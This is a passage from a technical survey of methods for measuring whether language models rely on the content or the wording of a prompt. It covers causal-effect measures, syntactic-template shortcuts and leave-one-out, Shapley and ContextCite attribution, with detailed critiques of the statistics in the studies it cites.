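A later version of the study added models from 2023, and the gap did not simply grow with model size. It was 9.0% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 5.2% in the much larger GPT-NeoX. Alpaca, the same LLaMA further trained on instructions, had a gap of 9.5%, but both of its effects were smaller, so it had become steadier partly by responding less to everything. Stolfo and colleagues also deleted the question from the templates. The total and direct effects then became about equal, as they would if the models were guessing, so the models had not been relying only on the rest of the text.

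### Ignoring half of the content

A question can have several pieces of content, and a model may use one and ignore another. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair share a context and differ in one term. For example, "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar". Without the negation, the entailment is reversed, because someone who has brown sugar has sugar. The correct label therefore depends on both the relation between the terms (which one is more general) and the direction of inference that the context permits, known as its *monotonicity*.

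Rozanova and colleagues started from samples of 400 examples and swapped either the context or the pair of terms. Some swaps reversed the correct label and others preserved it, which gave four sets of 14,270 to 25,960 edits each. They counted how often the model's label changed.

*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), the first version of the study, defined the causal effect as the mean prediction after the edit minus the mean before it. With two labels, changes in opposite directions can cancel. If a perfect model is tested on a set in which half the examples are entailments, an edit that reverses every label makes the model change every answer, but half the examples are still entailments afterwards, so the difference in means is zero. Counting changed answers avoids this cancellation. Both versions of the study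 report identical numbers for the term swaps, so probably only the definition changed, not the calculation.

The table gives those numbers for six of the eight models, with each model's accuracy on MNLI, a standard inference benchmark. HELP is a small training set made for monotonicity problems.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Changed, label should stay | Changed, label should change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
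| BERT-base (SNLI) | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-large (MNLI) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large (MNLI, HELP) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| BART-large (MNLI) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| BART-large (MNLI, HELP) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| InfoBERT | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

A program that randomly picks one label 78% of the time and the other 22% would produce the same two rates as BERT, because two such picks differ in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of cases. These edits give no sign that BERT used the relation between the terms, though the match doesn't prove that it was guessing. In the 2023 version, Rozanova and colleagues warn that pretrained models order their labels differently, and they ask others to check the results before relying on them.

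RoBERTa and BART used the relation but mostly failed on the contexts. Models trained only on the large benchmarks rarely changed their label when a new context required it, and RoBERTa's label changed no more often after those edits than after edits that should not have affected it. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that such models predict entailment whenever the second term is the more general one, with or without a negation.

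A model with that rule would change its answer whenever the terms were reversed, so it would look highly sensitive to content. It would never change its answer when the context changed, so it would also look perfectly robust to the context's wording. RoBERTa's scores for contexts fit this pattern, with the highest robustness and the lowest sensitivity in the group. A low rate of change after rewording is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless changing the meaning of the same part of the prompt also changes the answer when it should. A model can also do well on a paired test of one prompt element while ignoring a "not" elsewhere in the sentence.

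Training on HELP gave RoBERTa and BART the highest sensitivity to contexts. More data alone does not explain this, because another RoBERTa trained on four large benchmarks still ranked at the bottom for sensitivity. But training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 0.94 to 0.67, with the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" merged into one. If the three original labels are about equally common, a program that always answered "not entailed" would do as well. Rozanova and colleagues note that any training that discourages shortcuts may lower benchmark scores, but a fall to that level seems too large to come only from losing a shortcut.

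### Edits matched word by word

Replacing a story about T-shirts with one about a roller coaster changes the wording a great deal. A model's answer might stay the same after a small rewording but change after one this large. Han and colleagues tried to make the two kinds of edit similar in size by deriving each wording edit from its paired content edit, and they describe four ways to do this.

| Method | Content edit | Answer | Wording edit | Answer |
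|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | What is MASK times 20? | None | What MASK 50 times 20? | 1000 |
| Rephrase | How much is 10 multiplied by 50? | 500 | How much is 20 multiplied by 50? | 1000 |
| Replace | What is * times 20? | None | What * 50 times 20? | 1000 |
| Swap | 50 is What times 20? | 2.5 | is What 50 times 20? | 1000 |

The main experiments used only masking and rephrasing. Masking was used for three tasks in which particular words carry the content: two-digit multiplication, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and unscrambling words such as "hte". The procedure masked one word from a list of essential words, then made the matched edit by masking the nearest word that wasn't on the list. The other two tasks, Analytic Entailment and the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, had no such list, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each question to change its answer, then altered as few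 words as possible to restore the original answer.

Only questions that the model had answered correctly went through this process. The *approximated direct causal effect* (ADCE) is the share of answers that changed after content edits minus the share that changed after wording edits, and the latter share is the *approximated indirect causal effect* (AICE):

$$\text{ADCE} = P(\text{changed} \mid \text{content edit}) - \underbrace{P(\text{changed} \mid \text{wording edit})}_{\text{AICE}}$$

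If content edits change 92% of answers and wording edits change 15%, AICE is 0.15 and ADCE is 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. ADCE ranges from −1 to 1. Han and colleagues argue in an appendix that the positivity assumption holds because any content can be worded in a range of ways. That range does not supply the contradictory prompts that the exact effect requires, so the approximation is still necessary.

The tests covered twelve models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ADCE was positive for most models on most tasks. It rose with model size within families and correlated closely with accuracy ($R^2$ above 0.7). ADCE exceeded AICE in the four closed models. Open models were more sensitive to wording, but less so as they got larger.

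For Llama-3-8B on multiplication, ADCE was 0.733 and AICE 0.264. These add up to 0.997, so content edits changed 99.7% of the answers. Han and colleagues then introduced typing errors at increasing rates, up to 90% of words. Accuracy fell from 71% to 3%, and ADCE fell to 0.444. ADCE and AICE still added up to at least 0.99 at every error rate, so content edits always changed nearly every answer, and the whole fall in ADCE came from wording edits changing more answers. Han and colleagues suggest instead that the errors destroyed content and forced the model to rely on surface cues, but on this task ADCE is practically 1 minus AICE and gives no separate information about content.

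Han and colleagues also claim that the two measures barely change when many of the answer labels are wrong. Their table for that experiment exactly repeats the figures for typing errors, so readers can't check the claim.

### Faults in the matching and the baseline

Some of the edits are misclassified. The list of essential words for GSM8K includes "twice" and "dozen" but not "half", so masking "half" would count as a change of wording, although Han and colleagues use it as an example of a word that carries content. Some of the rephrased questions also change the content. One original asks what people aim to do at work, with the answer "complete job". The content edit asks about work breaks. The supposed wording edit asks about overtime hours, which is a different question from the original even though the answer is still "complete job". In such cases the design compares edits that change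 the correct answer with edits that preserve it, as Stolfo and colleagues did. This is a reasonable comparison, but it is not one between content and wording.

The rephrasing also favors Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the twelve models tested. The procedure had Claude answer each rewritten question and tried again, up to ten times, until Claude's answer had changed after a content edit or stayed the same after a wording edit. Since only four of the twelve models are closed, this weakens the contrast between closed and open models, at least on the two rephrased tasks.

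Han and colleagues ran a copy of Llama-3-70B with random weights as a baseline for no understanding, and report an ADCE of zero. The copy printed gibberish and answered nothing correctly, so there were no correct answers to edit, and the zero is a convention rather than a measurement. A better baseline would get some answers right without understanding the questions.

The experiment with CivilComments comes much closer to that, because the researchers planted the bad reason themselves. They made 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the 4,526 training comments fit a false association between identity terms and toxicity. On 200 test comments that fitted the association, ADCE fell while accuracy stayed high. On another 200 that broke it, accuracy and ADCE moved together. This is how the measure should behave. If a model labels a comment toxic because it mentions an identity, an edit that removes the insult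 but keeps the mention will leave the label unchanged, so fewer answers change after content edits and ADCE falls. This experiment is the most convincing evidence for ADCE because it shows the measure detecting a shortcut that accuracy misses.

Han and colleagues also built synthetic data with known effects of content and surface. Their estimates rose and fell with the true effects, but matched them in size only after both were rescaled to a range from 0 to 1. This supports using ADCE to rank conditions more than it supports reading 0.77 as the size of an effect.

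A high ADCE does not establish comprehension either. Suppose a program finds two numbers in the prompt and looks up their product in a stored table covering all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. If the researcher masks only the numbers as content words, the program would score a perfect 1, because masking a number would always change its output and masking "is" never would. A model that had merely memorized the phrase would score well for the same reason. A positive value does show that the answer depended more on the content words than on the words next to them, which is enough to reject the claim that the sentence pattern alone produced it. Masking is a weak test of anything beyond that because the edited question has no correct answer, so a guess, a refusal and a sensible request for the missing number all count as changes. With a content edit that has a new answer, such as 500, the researcher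 can at least check whether the model finds it.

Restricting the edits to correctly answered questions also makes models harder to compare. A weak model gets edits only to the easy questions it could solve, while a strong one also gets edits to hard questions. Comparing the models only on questions both answered correctly would remove this difference.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Han and colleagues also interpret ADCE using two quantities from Pearl's work. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that an effect would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither happened. Here the cause is the content edit, its absence is the matched wording edit, and the effect is a changed answer. PN is then the share of answers changed by the content edit that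 would have stayed the same under the wording edit. PS is the share of answers unchanged by the wording edit that the content edit would have changed.

Write $p_c$ for the rate of change after content edits and $p_w$ for the rate after wording edits. The derivation needs *monotonicity*, which has nothing to do with the monotonicity of contexts. Here it means that no question changes its answer after the wording edit but keeps it after the content edit. Every question then belongs to one of three groups. A share $p_w$ changes after both edits, a share $1 - p_c$ changes after neither, and the remaining $p_c - p_w$ changes after the content edit only. It follows that

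$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_c - p_w}{p_c} \qquad\qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_c - p_w}{1 - p_w}$$

and, since the numerator is ADCE in both cases,

$$\text{ADCE} = p_c \cdot \text{PN} = (1 - p_w) \cdot \text{PS}$$

With rates of 0.92 and 0.15, PN is 0.84 and PS is 0.91, and both products return 0.77.

The theorem in Han and colleagues' paper swaps the weights on PS and PN. It gives ADCE as half of $p_c \cdot \text{PS}$ plus half of $(1 - p_w) \cdot \text{PN}$. With rates of 0.92 and 0.15 the error would be small (0.772 instead of 0.77), but with rates of 0.5 and 0.1 the printed formula gives 0.47 when ADCE is 0.40. The mistake comes from the proof, which treats the wording edit as the cause and an unchanged answer as the effect. This exchanges the meanings of necessity and sufficiency, so the formula is correct under the proof's labels but wrong under the main text's interpretation, where content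 edits are necessary or sufficient for a change in the output.

The theorem also adds less than it seems to. Han and colleagues present ADCE as a two-way measure because it combines necessity with sufficiency. But under monotonicity, each of the two weighted terms equals half of ADCE, so either term alone gives the same information as their sum. The two rates of change also determine PN and PS.

A model, unlike a patient, can receive both treatments, so we can check monotonicity by counting. Suppose 100 questions give the following results.

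| | Wording edit changes the answer | Wording edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Content edit changes the answer** | 12 | 80 |
| **Content edit does not** | 3 | 5 |

The rates are again 92% and 15%, but three questions violate monotonicity. Counting directly gives a PN of 80/92 = 0.87 and a PS of 80/85 = 0.94, both slightly higher than the values from the formulas. Publishing these four counts would give readers more information than publishing ADCE and AICE, and would let them calculate PN and PS without assuming monotonicity.

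### Reruns and paired tests

Some answers would change without any edit. A model that samples its output and answers "1000" with probability 0.9 will give a different answer on about one rerun in ten. Keeping only the questions a model first answered correctly doesn't remove this noise, because some of those answers were lucky. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, about half of its correct answers will change on the next run, whether or not the researcher edits the prompt.

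Noise of this kind raises AICE directly. In the usual case it can only lower ADCE, because content edits that already change nearly every answer leave no room for noise to add more changes. If answers have a 10% chance of changing on a rerun, a model that is unaffected by wording and always responds to content would get an AICE of 0.10 and an ADCE of 0.90. Less consistent models would look more dependent on surface structure than they are, which might explain part of the difference between small and large models. Stolfo et al. and Rozanova et al. avoided the problem by comparing each model's most probable answers.

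The remedy is to rerun the unedited prompt as a third condition. If reruns change 10% of answers and wording edits change 15%, only about 5 percentage points are due to the wording. Subtracting the rerun rate from both terms of ADCE leaves it unchanged, so the correction matters mostly for claims about surface structure.

Once the rates are in hand, one still has to ask whether chance could have produced the difference between them. Both edits apply to the same questions, so the test should compare the edits question by question. McNemar's test, the standard choice for this, ignores questions on which the two edits agree, because those say nothing about which edit matters more. In the table above, 83 questions remain, and they split 80 to 3. If the edits were equally disruptive, each of the 83 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split that uneven would essentially never occur. The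 difference in rates has a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{83 - \frac{77^2}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the 80 and the 3 and $n$ is the number of questions. The 95% interval for ADCE then runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

Small datasets need such a test most. Han and colleagues report an ADCE of −0.071 for Llama-3-8B on Analytic Entailment, which would mean that wording edits disturbed its answers more than content edits did. The task has only 70 questions, and with an accuracy of 0.457 (below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers), about 32 of them were eligible. Each got two edits of each kind, which makes 64 pairs, or fewer if the figure comes from the 28 questions that Han and colleagues held back for testing. If only the content edit changed the answer in 10 pairs and only the wording edit did in 15, the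 difference would be −0.078, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 42% of the time. So the negative value is compatible with an effect of zero, which is what one would expect if the model were guessing.

Han and colleagues proposed instead that the model had the relevant knowledge but had not activated it. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 0.743 and ADCE to 0.318, but the training set included edited questions of the same kind as those in the test, so the model may partly have learned how such edits work. The more informative result is that instructions and two worked examples in the prompt raised the untuned model's accuracy to 0.771 and its ADCE to 0.455. The model evidently already had the ability, but the bare question did not elicit it.

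Two edits of the same question also tend to succeed or fail together, so 64 pairs from 32 questions contain less information than 64 separate questions would. A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole questions with replacement a few thousand times, keeping all the edits of each question together, and recompute ADCE for each sample. The spread of those values gives the confidence interval. Testing twelve models on five tasks makes 60 comparisons, and if none had a real effect, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

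## Meaningless prompts that keep the sentence pattern

The opposite of a matched rewording is a prompt like "What is chair times Tuesday?", which keeps the sentence pattern but removes the meaning. If a model still gives the answer to the original question, it can't have relied on the prompt's meaning. The sentence pattern may have been enough to produce the answer, but there are other possible explanations, and most of the difficulty is in ruling them out.

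Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They define a *syntactic template* as a sequence of parts of speech that is frequent in training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A *domain* is a subject area, such as geography. If questions about countries usually come in one template, a model might learn to answer with a country whenever a prompt has that template. Shaib and colleagues call a template $t$ spuriously predictive in domain $d$ when $P(t \mid d)$ is much larger than $P(t)$, and they use five settings to test whether models rely on such templates.

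| Setting | Prompt | Meaning | Template | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Broken | Kept | None |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Broken | Kept | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Kept | Changed | France |

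Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The model might have followed the template, repaired the garbled question, or produced the country that goes with Paris. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also put each pair, such as Paris and France, into a template from another domain. If the word "Paris" is enough to produce the answer, the model should still answer "France".

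### Training on one template per relation

The clearest results come from models that Shaib and colleagues trained themselves. They took facts from T-REx, a collection that links Wikipedia text to a database of relations such as country, occupation and genre, and gave each relation its own template. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations.

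The sentences were deliberately neutral, so that no word would give the relation away. For the country relation, the model had to continue "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France". The disfluent version was "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". In the cross-domain test, the same pair appeared in another relation's template, such as the one for genre, and the model still had to answer "France". The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models.

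| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

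The link between Paris and France is the same in both templates, so it cannot be the whole explanation, given the fall from 0.94 to 0.40 in the exact setting. Repair doesn't explain it either, since nothing in an exact prompt is garbled. The models' answers depended on the sentence, about as much in larger models as in small ones. The versions without instruction tuning behaved similarly.

It is less clear whether that is a fault. Because the sentences were neutral, only the template indicated which relation to use in a training prompt, so a model that learned to use the template had learned the task. Some of the published errors seem to reflect this. With "Catalonia" in the template for the relation "instance of", the model answered "province", but the expected answer was "Spain". With "United Kingdom" in the country template, it answered "England" instead of "London". Other errors were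 gibberish. The experiment establishes that a model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. But the words in ordinary questions also indicate what is being asked, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would follow the pattern over the words.

### The low scores on nonsense

A disfluent prompt has the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact one. If that sequence were the cue, accuracy should have stayed near 0.9, but in the 13B model it was 0.13. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not a typical case, because the model seldom gave the expected answer to such prompts. Zewe writes in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, the MIT news article about the study, that models often still gave the correct answer to complete nonsense, but these scores don't support that.

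Even a score of one in eight may owe little to the template. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) reports that always guessing the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on T-REx facts, and that the names of some entities give the answer away. Across all six models, disfluent prompts scored from 0.07 to 0.28 in-domain, though comparing this with the 22.0% is rough because the two studies don't use exactly the same relations. The disfluent prompts scored no higher in-domain than cross-domain.

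The models seem to ignore meaning in the antonym setting, but their high in-domain score there (0.93) could come from leftover meaning or from small words that stay in place. The antonym version of the country sentence is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment means, if anything, being attached, so the two reversals nearly cancel and the sentence still suggests a connection. It also keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" in their places, whereas the disfluent sentence keeps only "to".

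Under Shaib and colleagues' classification, a model that relies on syntax should score high in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts, and one that relies on particular words should score low on both. The OLMo-2 models scored high on one type and low on the other, so they fit neither description. The paraphrase scores also count against a purely syntactic account, since the 13B model still scored 0.84 without the template.

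Their formal measure hides this. For each domain it adds two averages, the probability of the original answer on prompts with broken meaning ($p^-$) and on prompts with intact meaning ($p^+$):

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(e \mid p^-)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[M(e \mid p^+)\big]$$

where $M(e \mid p)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct entity $e$. Reliance on syntax requires high performance on the intact prompts and a large fall in $R$ from in-domain to cross-domain. With the 13B accuracies in place of probabilities, $R$ falls from 1.465 to 0.81, and 0.525 of that fall of 0.655 comes from the exact and synonym prompts. A model could meet both conditions without ever answering a meaningless prompt. Shaib and colleagues do call the conditions necessary rather than sufficient.

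### Entity association and repair

A known mechanism could make "Paris" produce "France" almost regardless of the question. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". It broke the final logits down into the contribution of each attention head, then split each contribution by the tokens it came from. The paper's *subject heads* draw on the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the relation. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raised the score of "basketball". *Relation heads* draw on the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject.

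The contributions to each logit are added together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" adds 3 to the logits of "France" and "Seine", and a question about countries adds 2 to "France" and "Spain". "France" then gets 5, "Seine" 3 and "Spain" 2. If the question is garbled and adds nothing, "France" and "Seine" tie, so the model will still sometimes give the country. If the question is about another relation, it adds to the wrong candidates. This would account for both the fall in cross-domain accuracy and the 40% of answers that survived.

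*InversionView* (2024) reports findings consistent with this additive account, but they come from only 25 heads, so other mechanisms are possible. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) had already found that the relation contributes to predictions in models that fill in masked words. It masked the subject, leaving prompts like "[blank] was born in", and for more than half of the relations the predictions still correlated above 0.6 with those for the full prompt.

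Newer evidence suggests that models can repair garbled prompts. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave models sentences in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words. In one output, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". Here the model uses the sentence pattern to work out a meaning, so an answer can depend on syntax without the model ignoring meaning. *Word Form Matters* (2025) tested single words and found that the activation at a scrambled word grew more similar to the activation at the intact word through the layers, though less so with heavier scrambling.

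"Where is Paris undefined?" is easy to repair because its first three words already form a complete question. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is harder to repair because the real words around "Paris" suggest the wrong meaning, which made-up words would not do.

Sentences meant to be nonsense also often make some sense to readers. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly impossible or senseless sentences and asked people to rate them from 1 (nonsensical) to 7. Only 45.5% were classed as pure nonsense, and this fell to 24.5% when a language model supplied a context. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. Even these percentages look too high. With a context, raters gave the lowest score only 56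 times in total, so the 49 sentences in that 24.5% must include many that received it in just one of their four ratings. However, the raters agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.164).

The cross-domain comparison addresses both explanations when the score falls after a change of template, as it did for exact prompts in the trained models. Disfluent prompts showed no in-domain advantage, and their occasional right answers could all be due to entity association, repair or luck.

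### Sentiment140 and E-SNLI

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in models they had not trained. FlanV2, a collection of training tasks, combines each task's inputs with a fixed set of instruction templates. They used its versions of Sentiment140, in which the model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI, which contains natural language inference problems. Nobody outside the companies knows which templates GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick were trained on, so the researchers sorted the prompts by performance. They counted a combination of input and exact template as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain if it failed. They excluded inputs that the model got right under every template. The table gives in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy.

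| Task and model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.24 |
| Sentiment140, Llama-4 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| Sentiment140, GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.57 |
| E-SNLI, OLMo-2-7B | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.31 | 0.48, 0.43 |
| E-SNLI, Llama-4 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.73 |
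| E-SNLI, GPT-4o | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.89, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.21 |

Sorting by success would produce a fall even in a model that had learned no link between syntax and domain. Suppose half of the combinations are easy, with 90% accuracy under any sensible wording, and half are hard, with 30%. Of the exact prompts answered correctly, three quarters are easy, so synonyms score 0.75 on them. Of those answered wrongly, only one eighth are easy, so synonyms score 0.375. The fall, also 0.375, is about what OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o show on Sentiment140. OLMo-2-7B's paraphrase scores fit this explanation better than the syntactic one, because they fell by 0.35, nearly as much as the synonym scores, even though a paraphrase doesn't contain the template.

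Some of the cells are probably very small as well. The paper gives no counts, but Llama-4's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 (0.33, 0.67, 0.83, 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. GPT-4o's scores fit denominators of 16 and 14. These are the smallest cell sizes that fit the scores, and larger cells would rarely give fractions this simple. If these sizes are right, Llama-4 fell from 5 out of 6 to 5 out of 9 on disfluent prompts. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a difference at least that unlikely would occur by chance 58% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o's fall on synonyms is 14%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on synonyms. With cells of 8 and 9, that fall would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the selection effect applies there too.

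The altered instructions also keep much of the original content. One antonym prompt presented a tweet, asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" and listed the three labels. This question means the opposite of the original, so a model that gives the original label has missed the "not", and one that picks another label may be right but is marked wrong. If the disfluent prompts also kept the tweet and the labels, the task would be easy to guess.

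On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 in-domain with nonsense instructions and 0.44 with synonyms. Both sets of prompts keep the template, so reliance on syntax would predict similar scores, while ordinary comprehension would predict a higher score with synonyms. The scoring or some quirk of the rewritten prompts may be responsible for the gap.

Llama-4 scored almost the same in-domain and cross-domain on E-SNLI, which Shaib and colleagues classify as memorization of the pairs. The comparison can detect dependence on the template, but when there is none, it can't show whether the model memorized the pairs or worked out the task from the remaining text, because both would produce the same pattern of scores. Shaib and colleagues also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because OLMo-2-7B was the only model certain to have trained on this data.

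### Scrambling the order as well

A missing control that would help a great deal is to put the same words in a different order. If "Clouded Paris sit quickly?" brings out "France" as often as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" does, the pattern contributed nothing. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare the internal representations of different models. It removes word meaning and sentence structure separately, using software that replaces content words with pseudowords of matching length and letter patterns. For questions about Paris, with the name kept intact, the design would look like this.

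| | Sentence pattern kept | Sentence pattern removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Word meaning kept** | Where is Paris located? | Located Paris where is? |
| **Word meaning removed** | Where is Paris blocated? | Blocated Paris where is? |

The effect of the pattern is the difference between the columns, and one could measure it for both real words and pseudowords. If the effect were much larger for real words, the model would be using the pattern to combine meanings, as comprehension requires.

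No direct replication of Shaib and colleagues' work seems to have appeared by October 2026, and they didn't test reasoning models. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a separate study of word learning, reports strong dependence on sentence frames. Its models were trained on a corpus in which some nouns go with shapes and others with textures. They chose the right texture word 98–100% of the time when the familiar sentence frame was present, but only 14–24% of the time, below chance, when given just the noun. They may have matched the frame, or they may have defaulted to shapes, which dominated the corpus.

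Other work finds models relying on meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used tasks resembling invented languages and argues that the content of an instruction explains some outputs better than the surface statistics of its parts do. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked comprehension questions about pairs of nested sentences with identical syntax, one plausible and one implausible. Models sometimes ignored the structure and gave whatever answer was plausible, although a model that parsed the sentences should do equally well on both. This is the reverse of the shortcut that Shaib and colleagues were looking for.

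## Removing prompt elements one at a time and in combination

Every test so far began with a guess about which prompt element mattered, such as a number, a "not" or a sentence template. In a prompt of ninety sentences, a researcher may have no good guess. They can instead remove one element at a time, rerun the model and rank the elements by how far the probability of the original answer falls. The ranking doesn't show why an element matters, since a sentence can rank high because of the fact it states or because of its wording.

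### Leave-one-out

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ elements, and let $f(S)$ be the probability of the model's original answer when the prompt contains only the elements in $S$. The *leave-one-out* score of element $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(N) - f(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Removing each of a prompt's $n$ elements in turn takes $n + 1$ runs, including one on the full prompt. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used words as elements and avoided most of these runs by computing a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a word's embedding changes. The dot product of each embedding with its gradient approximates that word's score, so all $n$ scores can be estimated in one forward and one backward pass. They report that this method selected the same words for removal as the full set of runs. Using sentences or whole documents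 as elements also saves runs but gives a coarser ranking.

### Two copies of one fact

Suppose a prompt contains an email and an itinerary that both give a flight's departure time as 6:40, and the question asks when the flight leaves. Suppose also that the model gives "6:40" a probability of 0.9 when the prompt includes at least one of the documents and 0.1 when it includes neither. Leave-one-out then gives each document a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

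The email's score of 0 is correct for deleting the email and keeping the itinerary. But deleting everything with a score of 0 would be a mistake, because deleting both documents lowers the probability by 0.8.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, answers a different question. Imagine adding the elements to an empty prompt in random order. An element's Shapley value is the average rise in probability when its turn comes:

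$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In half of the orders, the email comes before the itinerary and raises the probability by 0.8. In the other half, the itinerary is already there and the email adds nothing. The average is 0.4 for each document, and the two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from including both documents instead of neither. Shapley values always add up to the total change in this way, so they can be used to divide the credit for it.

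A Shapley value of 0.4 for each document doesn't predict the effect of deleting either one. Removing the email changes the probability by 0 if the itinerary is present and by 0.8 if it is absent. Shapley values also fail to distinguish two copies of a fact from two facts that the model needs together. If the email gave only the flight number and the itinerary only listed departure times by flight number, so that the probability was 0.9 with both documents and 0.1 otherwise, each document's Shapley value would still be 0.4.

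| Score | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fall after removing both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in one case and 1.6 in the other, but the true joint effect is 0.8 in both. This mismatch shows that the elements interact, so it makes sense to report both kinds of score, along with the effect of removing together any elements that seem to carry the same information.

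The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the number of runs they require. An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the prompt's elements, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ elements. Averaging over a sample of random orders gives an estimate instead, but each order still takes about $n$ runs.

### A linear model fitted to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with far fewer runs. They split the context that accompanies a question into $d$ parts, usually sentences, and remove a random selection, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which sentences stayed, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response given those sentences. After $m$ such runs they fit a linear model to the log-odds:

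$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\ln\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)} - b - w\cdot v_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The last term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, a technique known as LASSO. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Without the penalty, 32 runs could not determine 98 weights, so the method depends on most sentences having little or no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually true for news summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B.

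The table compares costs for a context of that size.

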